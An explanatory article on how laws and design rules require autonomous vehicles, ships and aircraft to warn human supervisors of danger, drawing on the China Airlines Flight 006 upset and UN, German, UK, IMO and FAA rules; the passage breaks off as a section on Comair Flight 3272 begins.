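# How autonomous vehicles, ships and aircraft must warn their human supervisors of danger

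## What a reporting duty is and why it is needed

A reporting duty is a requirement that a machine tell a responsible human when there is danger or when it is nearing its own limits. The duty applies to machines that drive, sail or fly themselves for at least part of a journey while a person remains answerable for the outcome, such as a car that steers itself on a motorway, a cargo ship that holds its own course or an airliner on autopilot. The supervisor, the person who must receive the report, may be a driver, a pilot, a ship's master or an operator who monitors or controls the machine from a remote operations centre.

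*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device independently doing something that a human used to do. A reporting duty matters most under the form of automation that engineers call supervisory control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which looked to civilian machines for lessons about weapons, describes it in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) as a machine performing its tasks by itself while a human watches, gives instructions and can take back control.

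### The parts of the duty

A complete reporting duty specifies what triggers a warning, how early it must come, what it must contain, who must receive it, what the fallback is, and who or what has the authority to act.

The trigger is the condition that requires the machine to send an alert, which is any message intended to draw the supervisor's attention to a condition. It may be outside the machine, like an obstacle ahead, or inside it, like a failing sensor. Often the trigger is reaching the edge of the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road type, weather, speed and the state of its equipment. The code for autonomous ships adds a wider term, the operational envelope, for the capabilities and limits of the whole ship rather than those of one system. A badly chosen trigger causes false alarms (alerts without danger) or misses (danger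 without an alert), and reducing one usually increases the other.

Lead time is the time between an alert and the moment when human action would come too late. In cars, the most important alert is the transition demand, which tells the human to take over the driving. Takeover time is how long the human then needs to make a first deliberate control input. The lead time must cover both the takeover time and the time needed to brake, turn or climb.

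The content of a report is the information it gives about the danger, its urgency and the action needed. The recipient must be someone who can use that information. If nobody responds, the machine needs a fallback state, which is a predefined safer condition such as a controlled stop. An automated car reaches this state through a movement called the minimal risk manoeuvre. Authority to act determines whose decision counts after the report is sent, including whether the supervisor may override the machine (take control from an automated function).

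Reporting an accident to an authority is a separate obligation from warning a supervisor. One organisation reports to another after the harm has happened, to protect future travellers. It can also be done much more slowly, as the case in the next few paragraphs shows. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) records that the board heard of the accident less than three hours after it happened, which was soon enough to start an investigation. A message had to reach the crew within about a minute to be of any use to them.

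### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985 a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet with the autopilot engaged. In light turbulence an automatic system reduced the thrust of all four engines and then raised it again. The outer right engine did not regain thrust with the others, and about a minute and a half later it flamed out. The flight engineer told the captain about the failure, the captain ordered a restart, and the first officer asked air traffic control for a lower altitude.

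What they did not know was how much of its control the autopilot had used up. Uneven thrust was pulling the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally oppose this with the rudder on the tail, but this autopilot could not move the rudder. It had only the ailerons and spoilers, the surfaces on the wings that roll an aircraft, and it kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left. The flight recorder data in the NTSB report give the sequence:

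| Pacific time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at or near the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | at or near the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left; captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

The autopilot spent 67 seconds at or near its limit before the captain disconnected it. Over the following 33 seconds the aircraft fell more than 10,000 feet and rolled through almost a full circle. The pilots became disoriented in cloud and did not believe their instruments. They stabilised the aircraft at about 9,500 feet, after aerodynamic loads had torn large pieces off the tailplane. Two people suffered serious injuries.

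The captain had been watching the airspeed, which was falling dangerously. For most of the build-up to the loss of control, his attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank, showed nothing alarming, and the heading drifted by only about four degrees in nearly three minutes. Apart from the airspeed, only the control wheel showed that things were getting worse. Pilots do not regularly scan the wheel, and the captain's hands were not on it. The Board found that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

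The Board nevertheless attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction, his failure to monitor the instruments, and his over-reliance on the autopilot. It had grounds for this, since his training manual required him to trim the rudder and disengage the autopilot after an engine failure, and more than three minutes passed between the loss of thrust and the loss of control. But the same report cites research showing that people are poor monitors, and that someone who moves from monitoring to controlling needs time to work out what state the aircraft is in. The report made no recommendations, including any to improve the autopilot.

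A reporting duty would have made the machine partly responsible for alerting the captain. An alert set to go off at 20 degrees of wheel would have come at about 10:13:10, half a minute before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. He was so fixed on the airspeed that we can't know whether he would have heeded it, but it would have given him the fact he lacked, which another engine warning would not have done.

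### Norman's case for feedback

By the 1980s automation was drawing much of the blame for accidents of this sort. Bainbridge (1983) discussed the "ironies of automation", including how automating a process can add to the problems with its human operator, who remains responsible for abnormal conditions. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) accepted analyses like hers but concluded that the trouble was inadequate feedback to the people in charge. He argued that automation had reached an awkward intermediate stage, in which it could take over work that people used to do but could not handle every abnormality or keep up the stream of remarks that human colleagues normally exchange.

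He makes the point with two thought experiments. In one, a captain hands control to the autopilot. In the other, the captain hands it to the first officer, who flies by hand. To the captain, both are a kind of automation. If an engine loses power or fuel leaks from one wing, the autopilot compensates without alerting the crew, who notice only by chance. The first officer would probably remark that the aircraft needs more and more correction and wonder aloud why, which would be useful even if neither pilot knew the cause.

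Something similar happened on a flight that a captain described to NASA's voluntary reporting system in 1987. The second officer mentioned that a fuel tank was draining although he was not feeding the engines from it, and he could not explain why. The captain sent him to look at the wing, then noticed that the control wheel was turned well to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. A leak had left it about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been compensating.

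Norman's best evidence that automation is not itself to blame is a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while approaching an airport on Cape Cod, killing the captain, who had probably become incapacitated in flight. The first officer had called out that the approach was low and got no reply, but he thought little of it because this captain rarely replied. United Airlines had earlier studied the same problem in a simulator by having captains pretend to be subtly incapacitated during the approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilot needed between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise the situation and correct it.

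Norman treats the Flight 006 crew as unaware of the developing problem and writes that they had too little time once the autopilot reached its limit, but the NTSB found that they knew about the engine and had ample time to prevent the upset. His argument still holds in a narrower form, because the crew lacked feedback about the autopilot's shrinking margin. The argument also rests on only three cases and two thought experiments, with no controlled comparison. Norman planned a formal study but had so far only joined an informal rerun of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer again missed the position of the wheel in that rerun, even though he had read the report of the original incident.

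That rerun matters for the definition of a report because the information was technically available in all the cases, since the autopilot moves the same wheel that the pilots use. A system does not fulfil a reporting duty by leaving a fact where an attentive person could find it.

Norman says designers leave feedback out because the automation does not need it. An engineer asked to build a device that performs a function has finished when the device performs it. He admits that the remedy is hard. Any competent programmer could write a monitor for excessive wheel deflection, but the next accident will involve another system and a slightly different anomaly, and nobody in 1989 knew how to build a monitor for the general case. He also did not want more of the usual alarms, each with one fixed threshold and its own buzzer, because they were unreliable and there were already too many of them.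 Fifteen years after the 1990 version of the essay was published, he introduced it on his website as still relevant, "especially as automation moves into the auto industry".

### Levels of automation

An older scale of automation already treats informing the human as something a designer can turn up or down. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Later writers usually condense its long original table into ten short lines, as Ben Shneiderman does in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers options and the human still decides. From level 5 upward the computer carries out the action:

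| Level | What the computer does | When the human hears of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | Before the action |
| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes in a limited time | Before the action |
| 7 | Acts by itself | Afterwards, always |
| 8 | Acts by itself | Only on request |
| 9 | Acts by itself | Only if the computer decides to inform |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts by itself | The computer ignores the human |

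The machine does the same work at levels 7, 8 and 9, but the supervisor's position is quite different at each. The autopilot of Flight 006 fits level 8 best, if a glance at the control wheel counts as a request. Moving it to level 7 would not have helped much, because a message after every small correction would have given the crew a stream of notices about normal operation. They needed one notice that the autopilot was nearing the limit of its corrections. The scale grades reports about actions, while a reporting duty also covers dangers and margins, which may require a message before the machine has done anything unusual.

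The scale also has only one dimension, so any increase in automation looks like a loss of human control. Shneiderman calls it "mind-limiting" for this reason and argues that designers should seek high levels of both automation and human control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale in 2000 by splitting automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) contrasts the warning system that alerts pilots to rising ground with newer equipment that takes control if the pilot does not, and places the newer equipment at level 7. Because the functions have separate levels, a machine can steer entirely by itself and still be required to report fully to its supervisor on what it detects.

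### What a supervisor needs in order to intervene

A report is of little use if the handover that follows it goes badly. In *Beyond Asimov*, the robotics researchers Murphy and Woods (2009) proposed replacements for the three laws that Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots. Their third law requires that a robot have enough autonomy to protect its own existence, as long as the way it does so provides a smooth transfer of control. In a passage reprinted by the blog Moral Machines (2009), they wrote that robots need "responsiveness and smooth transfer of control". They address this demand to the people who build, commission and deploy robots, and trace whatever a robot does or fails to do to those people's decisions and assumptions, however autonomous the robot becomes.

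The ICRC lists three requirements for the human side of the transfer: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening.

The captain of Flight 006 had time and working controls but lacked awareness. Air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before their operators had time to deactivate the weapons. The ICRC warns that even a supervisor with awareness, time and working controls may fail, because people trust machines too much or shift moral responsibility onto them. For weapons, it suggests safeguards that always alert the operator and leave enough time to step in before an attack.

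To intervene, a remote operator needs a permanent communication link, and someone on board needs physical controls that respond. An emergency stop may not be enough, since a car that halts at once on a busy motorway creates a new danger and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A pilot who takes over has to fly the aircraft from whatever attitude it is in, which for the captain of Flight 006 was 64 degrees of bank.

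## How laws and operating rules impose the duty

A machine has no legal duties and cannot be penalised, so a rule about its warnings has to apply to a person or a company. Usually that is the manufacturer, the operator that runs the machine from day to day or, at sea, the ship's master.

The duty to warn takes different forms for different parties. A design requirement obliges the manufacturer to build a machine that can send the alert. A condition of approval lets an authority keep the machine out of service until someone has shown that the alert works. An operating procedure specifies which staff must watch for the alert and how they must respond. One warning may need all three. For example, a manufacturer can build an alert that reaches a remote operations centre, but only the company running the centre can assign someone to monitor it.

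Whether a rule is an operating procedure or a design requirement also affects who is blamed. The investigators of Flight 006 judged the captain against an operating procedure and did not judge anyone against a design requirement.

### Cars with a driver: UN Regulation 157

The first UN rules for self-driving cars, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), cover only systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation falls under a 1958 Geneva agreement in which countries approve vehicle types against common standards and recognise one another's approvals. According to *UN R79* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, a further supplement went to a vote in June 2026.

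The regulation requires the manufacturer to apply for approval, document the design and supply a sample vehicle to a technical service, which carries out the tests. If the vehicle meets the requirements, the authority must approve it.

The system must recognise every situation in which it needs to hand the driving back. The manufacturer has to declare which types of situation will produce a transition demand, so it chooses many of the triggers itself. The regulation requires several others, including a failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation, an empty driver's seat, an unbuckled belt and a driver who no longer seems available. It also sets minimum periods and types of signal, and requires the car to stop itself if the driver does not respond.

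The introduction to Regulation 157 leaves driver behaviour to national rules and to a separate UN forum on road traffic safety. A car can therefore comply fully with the regulation in a country whose law is vague about what the driver must do when the car issues a transition demand.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving in general, including vehicles with no driver. The texts have the same technical requirements but take effect differently because they belong to different agreements.

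One text is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve parties voted for it, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and three abstained. The vote established the regulation immediately, but it binds no manufacturer until a country adopts it into national law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, says each party should start the process of adopting some or all of the text, or explain in writing why it cannot. So far, NHTSA has followed up by opening a consultation in July 2026 on voluntary guidance for automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as running until July 2027.

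The other text, draft Regulation 185 under the 1958 agreement, was not yet adopted after the June vote. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by 30 January 2027. In early December 2026 it is still a draft, so no authority can yet approve a car under it. If adopted, it will enter into force the same day for all parties except those that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it from that date.

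UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, which does not fit the official timetable for Regulation 185. But the experts involved seem to regard the outcome as settled, since a workshop on implementing the regulation first met on 15 October, in the middle of the objection period.

The new texts require a different kind of evidence from the manufacturer, which must run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitor its vehicles after sale. The requirements on behaviour are mostly qualitative. For example, the system must give a user immediate feedback on whether an attempt to switch it on has worked. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, notes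 that the draft global regulation sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

The rules also separate systems that rely on a fallback user, a person who must take over on request, from systems that don't. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by a company that sells vehicle security software, explains that a system with a fallback user must check that this person is ready before handing over. If a system has no fallback user, there may be nobody in the vehicle to warn, and any report has to go to people elsewhere. The UN rules about those people are less settled. In October 2026 the UK was still proposing that countries agree on definitions for remote assistance, remote driving and other forms of remote support. It also suggested that new requirements might be needed for when a vehicle expects remote support and doesn't get it.

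### The German list for driverless cars

Germany had already settled much of this in its own law. Since July 2021 the German Road Traffic Act has allowed vehicles without a driver in operating areas that the authorities have approved, as long as each vehicle has a "technical supervision" (*Technische Aufsicht*). Despite the name this is a human being, who can deactivate the vehicle and release it to carry out particular manoeuvres. The Act does not require that person to watch the vehicle constantly, so the arrangement depends on what the vehicle reports:

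| What the vehicle must report | What the technical supervision must do |
|---|---|
| That it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, with possible manoeuvres and the data needed to judge them | Assess the manoeuvre, and release the vehicle for it if the data allow a judgement and it endangers nobody |
| That someone needs to deactivate the driving function, with enough time in reserve | Deactivate it without delay |
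| Any impairment of its own functioning, immediately | Take whatever measures road safety requires |
| Signals about its functional status | Evaluate them and act if necessary |

When the vehicle puts itself into its fallback state, the technical supervision must also contact the people inside at once.

The list mostly covers the vehicle's own condition and situations where it cannot legally proceed, such as when a lorry is unloading in its lane and a solid white line bars it from passing. It contains no general duty to report a danger on the road, like a child near the kerb. Under the Act, the vehicle is expected to handle such dangers itself, and a person who isn't watching could hardly help in time.

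Several parties share legal responsibility. The manufacturer must declare that the vehicle has the required equipment and show that its radio link is secure enough. The vehicle's keeper, typically the company that runs the service, must make sure someone carries out the technical supervision tasks. The Federal Motor Transport Authority decides whether the vehicle type gets an operating permit, and a state authority decides where it may run. If a vehicle reported properly but nobody was there to receive the report, the keeper would be in breach of the Act even though the manufacturer had met its obligations.

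For cars that still have a driver, an earlier part of the Act fills the gap that Regulation 157 leaves. It requires the driver to take over without delay when the system issues a takeover request, or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer work as intended.

### The UK Act and the transition demand

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a transition demand has a legal consequence as well as a practical one. The government authorises a vehicle to drive itself, and a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how it does so. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", is immune from offences that arise from the way it drives.

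A transition demand starts a transition period, by the end of which the user-in-charge must have taken control. Their immunity ends with the period, so criminal responsibility for the driving passes to them even if they haven't noticed the alert. That would be unfair if the alert were easy to miss, so the Act sets conditions that a vehicle with this kind of handover must meet before it is authorised. Its demands must be ones that a user-in-charge can be expected to perceive, the period must be long enough for them to prepare and take over, and the vehicle must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. It must also cope safely with a user who never responds.

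German and UK law treat a missed alert differently. In Germany, a driver who gets no alert must still act if the problem is obvious. In the UK, the user-in-charge generally keeps their immunity when an alert is missing, and the authorised entity is held responsible. The UK approach gives the manufacturer a stronger reason to avoid missed alerts. The German approach keeps some pressure on drivers to look up, which may be useful, but it also relies on them for monitoring that people do badly.

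For journeys with nobody in charge on board, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act provides for licensed operators with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Much of the scheme depends on further regulations. The Act became law in May 2024, and the government later set a target of bringing it fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

### Ships: a voluntary code and a binding certificate

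At sea, the main instrument is the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, and its provisions use "should" throughout. Under the timetable in the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments are to gather experience with the voluntary code first, then draft a mandatory one in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032.

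The code applies to cargo ships covered by the SOLAS convention, the main treaty on safety at sea, if they have autonomous or remotely operated functions that existing rules don't handle adequately. It excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft. It covers navigation and other functions, and even a fully crewed ship can fall under it if just one function is autonomous or remotely operated.

A voluntary code can still impose firm obligations on a particular ship, because the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) decides whether to certify it. The central document is the concept of operations, which describes the ship and lists its autonomous and remotely operated functions, who supervises each one, and from where.

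Suppose an owner wants a cargo ship to navigate itself between two ports while its master works from a remote operations centre. The owner describes this plan in the concept of operations, and a risk assessment then identifies the system's limits. If the navigation system is reliable only up to a certain wave height, that height becomes part of its operational design domain. The code recommends an alert when a critical system exceeds its operational design domain or is about to, so the ship should alert the master when waves exceed that height or are about to. The owner must also work out how alerts will reach the right people under the concept of operations. The flag state agrees the criteria for judging the whole arrangement, reviews the tests and, if satisfied, issues a safety certificate.

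The record attached to the certificate describes the concept of operations, summarises who is responsible for which tasks, and lists the remote operations centres allowed to run the ship. Each centre needs a separate certificate for every ship it operates, with a record of any restrictions and of the quality of the communication link. By this stage the owner has much less freedom than the word "should" suggests. If the owner changes the ship or its equipment in a way that alters the concept of operations, the affected part of the risk assessment must be redone. For example, the code says that if a centre's operators are approved to control one ship, adding a second may mean reviewing the assumptions behind that approval.

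The drawback is that requirements can differ from ship to ship. Two flag states could accept different alerts for almost identical vessels, and the code gives only examples of alerts. At least a ship that changes flag loses its certificate and needs a new one from the new flag state.

The code is more definite about who should receive the alerts. A human master is responsible for the ship at all times, whatever its mode of operation, and a ship has only one master at a time. The master may be ashore if nobody is on board, but otherwise should be on the ship. In either place, the master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times. The owner and the flag state determine the alerts, and the company that operates the ship must write the related procedures, including those for keeping watch, into its safety management system.

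### Aircraft: certification and its limits

Aviation has had binding rules of this sort for much longer. In the United States, section 25.1322 of the federal aviation regulations requires airliner alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify an abnormal condition and decide what to do. The crew must be able to detect and understand the alerts in all foreseeable operating conditions. The rule binds the applicant for the type certificate (the official approval of an aircraft design), who is nearly always the manufacturer. Europe has a very similar rule.

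The rule requires manufacturers to inform the crew but does not list every condition that needs an alert. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) fills in some of the detail through advisory circulars, which describe acceptable but not compulsory ways to comply. In its circular on flight guidance systems, the FAA advises manufacturers to consider a timely alert when the autopilot is holding a sustained roll command to compensate for something like uneven thrust or a fuel imbalance. The crew could then disconnect the autopilot and take control before it disengages by itself. The captain of Flight 006 lacked a very similar alert.

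Certification also has the weakness that a new version of an old design can often follow older rules in some respects, so manufacturers may keep building aircraft that don't meet an alerting requirement for years after it takes effect. The Boeing 737 is the best-known case. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US Congress passed a law in 2020 that barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after 27 December 2022. Two more versions of the MAX were still awaiting certification as the date approached, and Congress exempted them but required other safety improvements instead.

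US rules require airlines themselves to equip their larger aircraft with systems that warn of terrain and of other aircraft, so an airline can be in breach even if the manufacturer has met all its obligations.

For drones, operating rules came first. The main US rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, requires the pilot or an observer to keep the aircraft in sight, and operators who want to fly beyond that range have needed individual permission. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a standing rule for such flights, Part 108, and reopened comments on some points early in 2026. Anyone planning flights should check for a final rule, which may differ from the proposal.

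Under the proposal, the operating company would hold the permission and appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility. Flight coordinators would oversee the flights and step in where the system allows it, but there would be no pilot in the traditional sense. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet FAA-accepted industry standards. Much of what a drone must report to its flight coordinator would then depend on those standards, which committees with many industry members usually write.

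### Proving that the machine reports

Under Regulation 157, a car manufacturer must begin proving before sale that its system meets the requirements. It shows the technical service how the system does so, partly through documents and partly through tests on a track and on public roads. A test can confirm that an unbuckled belt produces a transition demand, but tests can't reproduce every road, so the technical service has to judge the manufacturer's reasoning for much else. For example, the manufacturer chooses which signs of availability the driver monitoring system detects, such as blinking or head movement, and has to justify their number and combination with documented evidence.

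After a car is sold, the evidence comes from its data recorder. Under Regulation 157, the recorder's purpose is to establish how the system and the driver interacted, and the system may not switch on unless the recorder is working. The recorder logs events such as activation, deactivation and transition demands, which are requests for the driver to take over. An investigator can use the log to tell whether the car made such a request and when the driver took over, which could decide who was responsible under a law like the UK's.

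An event log is much weaker evidence of an alert the car failed to give, because an alert that never came leaves no entry. To find such a failure, an investigator has to know what was happening around the car. The 2026 UN rules partly address this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April 2026 correction to the draft global regulation that makes it mandatory to record images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. These images should show what the car faced just before a crash. They may not go back far enough to show why the car asked for help, or failed to, because Regulation 157 normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop itself.

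The German Act goes further for driverless vehicles. The keeper must store data including the vehicle's position, releases of alternative manoeuvres and the performance of the communication link. Near-accidents are among the events that trigger this duty. They are useful for finding misses, and they are far more common than crashes.

The ship code has the broadest approach to record-keeping. It says ships should store their logs electronically for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct a complete record of operations, including remote control and automated decisions. The flag state and accident investigators can ask for these logs. Every ship the code covers should also carry a voyage data recorder, the maritime counterpart of a flight recorder. A complete record lets an investigator compare the alerts the master received with those the master should have received in those conditions.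 Thirty days is short for some purposes, though, because a ship can spend longer than that between major ports, and a sensor may deteriorate so slowly that the first missed alerts are no longer in the log when someone checks it.

### Precise rules or goals

Regulation 157 contains many precise rules, whereas the 2026 UN texts, the ship code and the aviation rule on crew alerting mostly set goals and leave the manufacturer or owner to show how it has met them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces a session report in which Japan's representative said that the UN texts rely more on safety management, safety cases and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

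A precise rule is easy to check. An inspector can time a transition demand with a stopwatch, and a manufacturer that misses the required figure can't win approval by arguing. Drivers also benefit, because the warning in a hired car works much like the one in their own. But a precise rule fits the situation its drafters had in mind. The original Regulation 157 limited the system to 60 km/h, and the UN had to amend it before cars could use the system at motorway speeds. Norman's worry about cockpit alarms applies here too, since a rule written after one accident may not help prevent the next.

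Carmakers and their suppliers prefer rules that set goals. Their international associations told the UN forum in June 2026 that the safety-case approach ensures high levels of safety while leaving room for innovation. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but they are right about triggers for independent reasons. Nobody can list in advance every condition in which a driverless car might need help, and the company that built the system should know its limits better than a regulator does. The argument is stronger for autonomous ships, which are few and vary widely in design.

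Papers that governments submitted in October 2026, four months after the vote, already show the trouble with regulating by goals. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, pointed out that the text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. They asked for signals that use more than one sense, for warnings that escalate when the user isn't re-engaging, and for the car to suspend the films or games it provides as soon as the handover starts. Regulation 157 already has versions of all three. The UK found that draft Regulation 185 has no specific provision for assessing some of its requirements. An authority can still ask about such a requirement, but two authorities may accept different answers, and under the 1958 agreement each would normally have to recognise the other's approval. *First UN Global Regulations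 on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, rightly treats the rules as a beginning and not as final.

A regulator can combine goals with precise rules. Goals suit the triggers for a warning, because the dangers vary so much between machines and places. The signal and the minimum time to respond can be set by precise rules, because drivers are much the same in every car. Regulation 157 already works roughly this way. The manufacturer declares most of the situations in which its car will signal the driver to take over, and the regulation specifies how the car must give that signal.

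## How a machine recognises approaching danger

A machine can issue a warning because of a hazard in the world, such as a lorry braking ahead, or because it is nearing its own limits, as when fog shortens the range of its cameras. When a collision is imminent, Regulation 157 requires the car to brake or steer by itself, because a driver couldn't take over in time. The transition demand, which is the car's request for the driver to take over, is mainly for limits such as roadworks the system can't handle, missing lane markings or a failed sensor.

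For either trigger, the machine needs a quantity that it can measure continuously and compare with a threshold.

### Time to collision

The simplest measure of danger from a hazard ahead is the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed (the speed at which the gap shrinks). Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 60 metres behind a lorry travelling at 20 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 10 metres every second, so the time to collision is 6 seconds.

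How dangerous that is depends on the brakes. A car that closes at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a uses up a distance of v²/2a before it stops closing. Dividing by v gives v/2a, the shortest time to collision from which braking alone can prevent the crash. The United Nations uses this reasoning in Regulation 157 for a vehicle that cuts in from the next lane. The automated car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision, when the other vehicle's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking, is more than:

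closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

The 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second the formula gives about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of just under 12 metres.

Time to collision assumes that both vehicles keep their speed and direction, and the cut-in rule applies only if the other vehicle keeps its speed. If the lorry in the example brakes at 4 m/s², the closing speed grows every second and the gap closes when 10t + 2t² = 60, which is after 3.5 seconds. The simple formula still gives 6 seconds at the moment the lorry begins to brake. If the two vehicles start at the same speed, the initial closing speed is zero and the formula gives an infinite time, however small the gap. Regulation 157 deals with this partly by setting a minimum gap, which for a car at 60 km/h is 1.6 seconds of travel, or about 27 metres. It also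 requires the car to be able to avoid a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as possible.

When a target turns, a machine relying on the formula can get no warning of the turn and then raise a false alarm. Suppose two ships sail side by side at 12 knots, one nautical mile apart. Their closing speed is zero, so the formula predicts no collision. If one turns 90 degrees towards the other, the closing speed jumps to 12 knots and the formula predicts a collision in five minutes. But the other ship is still moving ahead, so the turning ship will pass behind it, never closer than about 0.7 nautical miles.

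Navigators therefore use the closest point of approach, which gives how near the other vessel will come and when. If r is the other vessel's position relative to one's own ship and v is its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at t = −(r·v)/|v|², which is two and a half minutes after the turn in this example. This calculation also assumes steady courses, so the machine has to predict what other vessels will do. In the ship code, the IMO recommends that an autonomous navigation system continuously project how the situation will develop and alert the master when circumstances require a departure from the voyage plan.

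### Measuring the machine's own limits

A machine monitors its operational design domain by comparing present conditions with the conditions its designers declared. Some comparisons are easy. At the start of a journey, a car can find from its map where the motorway ends, so Regulation 157 calls reaching that point a planned event. Heavy rain, an approaching ambulance or a load falling from a lorry is an unplanned event, which the car has to detect on the way.

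Under the ship code, each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its design domain. A limit is of little use if nothing on board can measure it. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), a report on a 1997 airliner crash, gives an example. Regulators certified aircraft to fly in icing conditions defined partly by the size of the water droplets, but a pilot can't tell a 40-micron droplet from a 100-micron one. The NTSB considered it virtually inevitable that crews would fly outside those conditions without knowing it.

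Regulation 157 requires a car's automated driving system to continuously check for equipment failures and monitor the range of its sensors. For example, after the car starts, the system must detect at least one object at or beyond the range the manufacturer declared. Sensor range limits the safe speed. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h, ignoring any delay before braking. If fog halves the distance at which its sensors reliably detect a stationary car, from 130 metres to 65, the moving car can stop in time only from about 92 km/h or less.

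The regulation lets the system lower its own maximum speed in such conditions. This is sensible, but the driver may see the car slow down without being told why. Similarly, the autopilot in Norman's example corrected for a fuel leak without alerting the crew.

Loss of redundancy is harder to see from outside. A ship with two independent steering systems steers just as well after one has failed, but a second failure would leave it without steering. A monitor that checks only how well the ship follows its course would miss the first failure, so it has to test the spare equipment too.

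Control margin is the amount of correction a machine still has available. Dividing it by the rate at which the machine is using it up gives the time left before the limit, a measure similar to time to collision. On Flight 006, the autopilot turned the control wheel from 7 to about 20 degrees in 40 seconds, and its limit was 22.9 degrees. At that rate it would have reached the limit in about nine more seconds, but it took 33 because the movement slowed. The estimate was poor, though it erred towards warning too early.

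### The alerts in the ship code

The ship code lists five examples of conditions that should produce an alert:

| Condition | What has to be detected |
|---|---|
| The ship enters a fallback state, or the need to enter one becomes apparent | A change in the ship's own state |
| The ship leaves its operational envelope and can't enter a fallback state | Failure of the fallback itself |
| Equipment fails and affects an autonomous or remote function, or makes operation much riskier, for example through loss of redundancy | The health of equipment, including spares |
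| A critical system "exceeds or is about to exceed" its design domain | Present conditions, and a forecast |
| Something fails in the remote operations centre, such as its power, a workstation, communications or software | Faults on shore, which the ship can't inspect |

These are in addition to a conventional ship's alerts, which cover hazards such as another vessel on a dangerous course. All five listed examples are about the ship, its equipment or the equipment on shore.

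In the most serious condition, which the code calls "unsafe", degraded performance has taken the ship outside its envelope and the ship has not reached a fallback state. A single system can leave its design domain while the ship as a whole stays within its envelope. If fog obscures the cameras' view but the radar is good enough for safe navigation, the ship is degraded under the code but may continue. The master may still need an alert, because the cameras could be critical later in the voyage.

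The words "about to" make prediction part of the duty. If a navigation system is reliable in waves of up to 4 metres and the waves are now 3.2 metres high and growing by 0.2 metres an hour, the ship will reach the limit in about four hours. The code doesn't specify how soon "about to" is, so the owner and the flag state have to agree on it. Some limits can't be forecast. If a computer fails without any earlier symptom, for example, the alert can only come afterwards.

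### Comair Flight 3272

On 9 January 1997 an Embraer EMB-120, a twin-engined propeller aircraft with 29 people on board, was approaching Detroit on autopilot. A thin, rough layer of ice had formed on its wings, and the pilots may not have been able to see it. Air traffic control told them to slow to 150 knots and then to turn left.

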